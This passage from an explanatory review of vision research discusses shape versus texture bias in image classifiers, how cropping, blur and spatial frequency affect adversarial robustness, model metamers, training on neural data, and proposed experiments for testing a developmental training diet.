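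Gains in shape bias can also be due to chance. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, tested a range of methods for reducing texture bias and found that some had no significant effect under rigorous statistical testing. Training was also quite unstable with some of the methods, so a single run can make a method look better than it is. This matters most for small gains in shape bias, such as some of CombDiet's.

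### How cropping and other alterations produce texture bias

Hermann and colleagues also asked where texture bias comes from. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Convolutional networks can therefore learn shape easily, and something about ordinary ImageNet training must make them favor texture.

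Part of the cause is how researchers crop the pictures. Standard training replaces each photograph with a random piece covering 8% to 100% of its area, enlarged to full size. A small piece of an elephant contains plenty of skin but seldom the whole outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped every picture around its centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

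They then added colour distortion, blur and noise to randomly chosen training pictures. The changes in this table are cumulative.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
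| With more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the network did name the shape more than three times as often by the end. It also got better at recognising sketches, from 22.4% to 30.5%.

The network's design mattered less. CORnet-S, which imitates the primate visual system, had a shape bias of only 20.3%, and replacing convolution with a local form of self-attention made little difference. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the data is the most important factor, which supports the general idea behind visual diets. But they applied their alterations in random order throughout training, so a large gain in shape bias doesn't require a developmental schedule. In a comparison between diets, training one network with gentler crops than the other could by itself produce a gap of several points.

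### Where a network looks

An attribution map is a heatmap of the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. Lu and colleagues mainly used Grad-CAM, which works on the network's last convolutional layer. Each channel in that layer responds to some pattern and produces a map of where the pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much its channel matters to the chosen answer, measured by the gradient of that answer's score, and adds the weighted maps together.

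The heatmap shows which part of the picture the network used, but not which features it used there. A network that uses a dog's outline and one that uses its fur can both produce a heatmap covering the dog. The maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50 divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and can easily contain both an edge and the texture beside it.

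Researchers could test whether a diet-trained network uses the outline by altering one cue inside the highlighted area, for example by scrambling the fur while keeping the edges, and measuring how much the answer's score changes.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Spatial frequency describes how fine a pattern is, usually as the number of light-dark cycles across a picture. A face's overall shading has a low frequency, and the grain of its skin has a high one. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether robust networks rely more on low frequencies than on high ones.

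One experiment used hybrid images that combined the coarse patterns of one picture with the fine patterns of another from a different class. Moving the dividing line between coarse and fine showed the point at which a network switched from one answer to the other. All the robust networks tested on CIFAR-10, whether trained against attacks or against corruption, needed less of the coarse picture than ordinary networks did before they assigned the image to the coarse picture's class.

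They also looked for the smallest perturbation that would turn each picture into a chosen wrong class, and measured its frequencies. The perturbations that fooled ordinary networks were mostly fine-grained, while those that fooled robust networks were larger and coarser. Li and colleagues suggest this is because natural images vary most at low frequencies, so classes tend to differ more in their coarse patterns, and an attacker has to make a bigger change to move a picture from one class to another.

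*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that units in robust networks matched the preferred spatial frequencies of real neurons more closely than units in ordinary networks did. This comparison used the layer that best predicted activity in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1), the first visual area of the cortex.

### How blur can move a weakness

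To test the idea directly, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a network and trained the network behind it. The blur was still there at test time, and they computed their attacks through it. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a wave with a length of $L$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$$

Their main CIFAR-10 network used a $\sigma$ of 1.5 pixels. A wave 4 pixels long keeps about 6% of its strength, but one 16 pixels long keeps about 84%. If an attacker may change each pixel by 4 steps out of 255, a perturbation made of the longer waves still reaches the network at a strength of about 3.4 steps. The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel may change but not how coarse the pattern is, so the attacker can switch to coarser patterns.

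Li and colleagues report that blurring improved robustness to both attacks and corruption, but too much blurring lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. With blurring, the smallest perturbations that fooled the network were larger and coarser, so the network was harder to fool and its remaining weakness had shifted towards coarser patterns.

Blur during training could move a weakness in a similar way, even when the test pictures are sharp. A network trained without fine detail will learn other patterns that predict the label, and some of these may be coarse but faint, such as a slight gradient of light behind aeroplanes. An attacker could reverse that gradient without anyone noticing. The developmental diet's contrast threshold might help, since it removes faint coarse patterns too.

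The network may also keep using fine patterns. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images let a network recognise pictures from a wider range of frequency bands. That helps with damaged pictures, because the network can use whichever band survives. It may not help against an attacker, who can target the weakest band.

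When training goes gradually from blurred to sharp pictures, a network can lose what it learned from the blurred ones. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, networks trained this way did no better on the most heavily blurred pictures than a network that had never seen blur, while a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures beat people on them by about 10%. Networks trained on the developmental diet kept their shape bias to the end of training, but these results are a reason to check whether they can also still recognise things from coarse patterns alone.

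Researchers could measure the size and spatial frequency of the smallest successful perturbations to find out whether a diet has reduced a weakness or only moved it to other frequencies. If the perturbations became coarser but no larger, the diet would only have moved the weakness. Attacks restricted to one frequency band at a time would add detail, but only an attack that is not restricted by frequency measures robust accuracy.

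### Human and network frequency channels

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used noise to measure which frequencies people and networks depend on. They turned ImageNet pictures grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (the highest frequency is twice the lowest). For each band, they found how much noise it took to lower accuracy to 50% on a 16-category task. Noise reduces accuracy most when it is in a band the observer relies on, so the results show the observer's "channel", the range of frequencies it relies on.

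The 14 people had a channel one octave wide, about as wide as the one people use to read letters. All 76 networks had wider channels, from 2.3 octaves for a self-attention network to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where the highest frequency in the channel was about 63 times the lowest. Noise that was too fine or too coarse to bother a person still disrupted the networks.

Adversarial training widened the channel, making it less like a person's. A channel can be wide and still be centred on low frequencies, so this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result. Subramanian and colleagues consider the two results broadly consistent.

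The measured widths depend partly on the method. A network with near 50% accuracy on the grey, low-contrast pictures needs only a little noise in any band to reach the threshold, so its channel may look wide just because it classifies such pictures poorly. Six octaves is also nearly the whole range tested, so the exact width of the widest channels is uncertain. In people, removing a band from the picture gives different results from adding noise to it.

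### Shape bias without robustness

The same 76 networks suggest that shape bias can increase without adversarial robustness increasing too. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias. Among the adversarially trained networks, however, those with wider channels were more robust. A change that narrows the channel might therefore come with a higher shape bias but no gain in robustness, or even a loss.

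Self-attention networks and very large convolutional networks had some of the highest shape biases in the study, but most networks without adversarial training did poorly under a 32-step PGD attack. The attack budget was 0.1, which may not be on the usual 0 to 1 pixel scale because the researchers rescaled the pictures. The networks can still be compared with each other, since all of them faced the same attack.

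Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Their results support this only weakly, because the most robust networks in the study had wide channels, and they acknowledge that the relationship may not be causal. Narrowing the channel directly and then attacking the network would test the idea better than comparing existing networks, which differ in many other ways.

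Shape bias and resistance to attack rose together under the developmental diet. To test whether shape bias caused the resistance, researchers could use the image alterations from Hermann and colleagues to train a second network to the same shape bias as a diet-trained one, then attack both. If only the diet-trained network resisted, shape bias could not explain the resistance.

### Whether perturbations transfer

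Another way to compare two networks' features is to make adversarial perturbations against one and test them on the other. Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because networks share non-robust features. If that is right and a diet changes those features, perturbations made for an ordinary network should mostly fail on a diet-trained one.

The perturbations might also fail to transfer for reasons other than the diet changing which features are learned. The diet-trained network may use the same features but need a larger perturbation before it makes an error. Or the perturbations may exploit accidents of one network's training, as Nakkiran's did, in which case they would also fail to transfer between two ordinary networks.

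A fairer test would use at least two diet-trained networks and two ordinary ones, all trained from different starting weights, and would set the perturbation budgets so that direct attacks succeeded equally often on both kinds. If perturbations then transferred easily within each kind but rarely between kinds, the two kinds would probably be using different fragile features. If perturbations transferred poorly between all the networks, the test would reveal little about features.

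### Model metamers

Model metamers are images that look different to a person but produce nearly the same response in a network. They are the reverse of adversarial examples, which look the same to a person but produce different responses in a network. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used metamers to find out which differences between images have little effect on a network's responses.

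They made a metamer of a photograph $x_0$ much as Harrington and Deza made their images, by adjusting random noise, but they matched many different layers. The adjustment minimised

$$\frac{\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x_0)\|}{\|\phi_k(x_0)\|}$$

where $\phi_k$ is the network's response at layer $k$. They kept the result only if the responses matched far better than those to two random pictures would and the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, its metamer of a dog should still look like a dog.

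Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. Those from late layers often looked like noise, and people's accuracy at recognizing them fell almost to chance. This happened with networks trained on labels, self-supervised networks and networks trained on very large datasets.

Painting-style training greatly increases shape bias, but metamers from networks trained this way were as hard for people to recognise as those from an ordinary network. A network can therefore follow shape on cue-conflict pictures and still respond to a patch of noise as it would to a picture of a dog. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But many late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks were still unrecognisable.

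Robustness itself doesn't seem to make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 visual networks, the more robust ones had more recognisable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex.

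Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, and metamers that were hard for people were generally hard for other networks too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities, since metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

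A network could pass this test without recognising anything. If it passed its input through unchanged, its only metamer would be the original picture, and it would score perfectly. The search also finds only some of the images that a network treats as equivalent, and the results depend heavily on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a method without gradients and found late-layer images from ordinary networks that other networks recognised far more often than metamers, even though the images lay further from the original photographs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched one image to several networks at once and obtained natural-looking results from late layers. An unrecognisable metamer therefore proves that a network ignores something people need, but not that it has learned nothing people would recognise.

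Metamers would be a useful test of the developmental diet because they don't depend on a choice between shape and texture. If the diet gives a network more human-like features, people should recognise its late-layer metamers more often than those of the painting-style network.

### Training directly on human or animal data

Researchers can also reward a network directly for resembling people or animals, rather than changing the pictures it learns from. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures and to treat pictures as similar when neural recordings showed that a mouse's primary visual cortex responded similarly to them. In a separate experiment, a VGG-19 network was trained on small grey ImageNet pictures while also learning to predict the responses of a monkey's primary visual cortex.

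| Network | Average smallest successful perturbation, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34 |
| ResNet-18, with mouse data | 3.09 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93 |
| VGG-19, with monkey data | 2.64 |

These are good white-box results because Li and colleagues used a strong attack that looks for the smallest change and checked it against several others, but the gains are modest. The CIFAR-10 ranking allows perturbations of up to 8 steps, about three standard deviations above the average perturbation that fooled the mouse-trained network. Attacks that large would probably change nearly all the network's answers.

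The mouse data helped more than the monkey data, although monkey vision is much more like human vision. Li and colleagues point out that mouse neurons prefer much coarser patterns, about 2.7 cycles per image in the recordings, compared with 16.3 for monkey neurons. The mouse-trained network also shifted further toward coarse patterns. The two experiments used different networks, pictures and training methods, so they are not a clean comparison of species. But they suggest that much of the benefit came from a preference for coarse patterns, which may have little to do with being human-like.

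Fel and colleagues (2022) and Linsley and colleagues (2023) used maps of human attention, which show the parts of a picture that people find important. Training a network to match these maps has the same weakness as Grad-CAM. The network may learn to look at a dog's head, but the fur there may also contain fragile patterns. Researchers need a separate adversarial attack to find out which patterns the network uses there.

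Human similarity judgements can also constrain the network. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes work at Google DeepMind that uses odd-one-out questions. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. The existing human data covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large model without overfitting. The researchers therefore used the data to train a small addition to a frozen model. They then had the combined model answer millions of odd-one-out questions about a million other pictures, and trained further models on its answers.

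The retrained models agreed with people much more often. They also learned new categories better from a single example and performed better when the type of picture changed. These results show better alignment and generalisation, but the tests included no adversarial attacks. Like the similarity scores for Ecoset, they don't show that the models resist small perturbations.

### A test that would separate the explanations

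The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest a more decisive test, in which researchers could build the same kind of dataset from a diet-trained network and see what a new network learns from it. The "robust" images in those experiments are in effect metamers of an adversarially trained network, generated by starting from another photograph instead of noise.

They would first train two networks of the same design, one on the developmental diet and one on ordinary pictures, and use each to make a set of "robust" images. They would then train a new network on each set with standard training and attack both new networks. The set made with the network trained on ordinary pictures would serve as the control.

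The second half of the test would check whether fragile features remain. The researchers would repeat the mislabelled-image experiment with perturbations made against the diet-trained network, using the fixed order of classes to avoid the leakage that Goh found. If another new network learned real classes from these images, the perturbations must have contained useful patterns.

| "Robust" pictures make a new network robust | Mislabelled pictures teach a new network real classes | Most likely explanation |
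|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The diet replaced many fragile features, and the remaining weaknesses are mostly accidents of training |
| Yes | Yes | The diet added robust features, but the network still uses fragile ones |
| No | Yes | The network uses much the same fragile features, less sensitively |
| No | No | The cause lies elsewhere, or the attack was too weak to produce useful perturbations |

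In the second half, a perturbation that fools an ordinary network may be too small to fool a diet-trained one, so researchers should compare the two both at the same perturbation budget and at budgets where the attacks succeed equally often. But larger budgets make the perturbation more likely to contain something a person could recognise, in which case the new network would be learning from robust features.

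A third network, adversarially trained with a very small budget, would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers could choose the budget so that this network matched the diet-trained network's robust accuracy. If new networks learned the same features from both networks' images, the diet would be a way to get what weak adversarial training already provides with less computation. If the diet-trained network's images produced a new network with equal robustness but a much higher shape bias, that would be strong evidence that the diet-trained network had learned different features.
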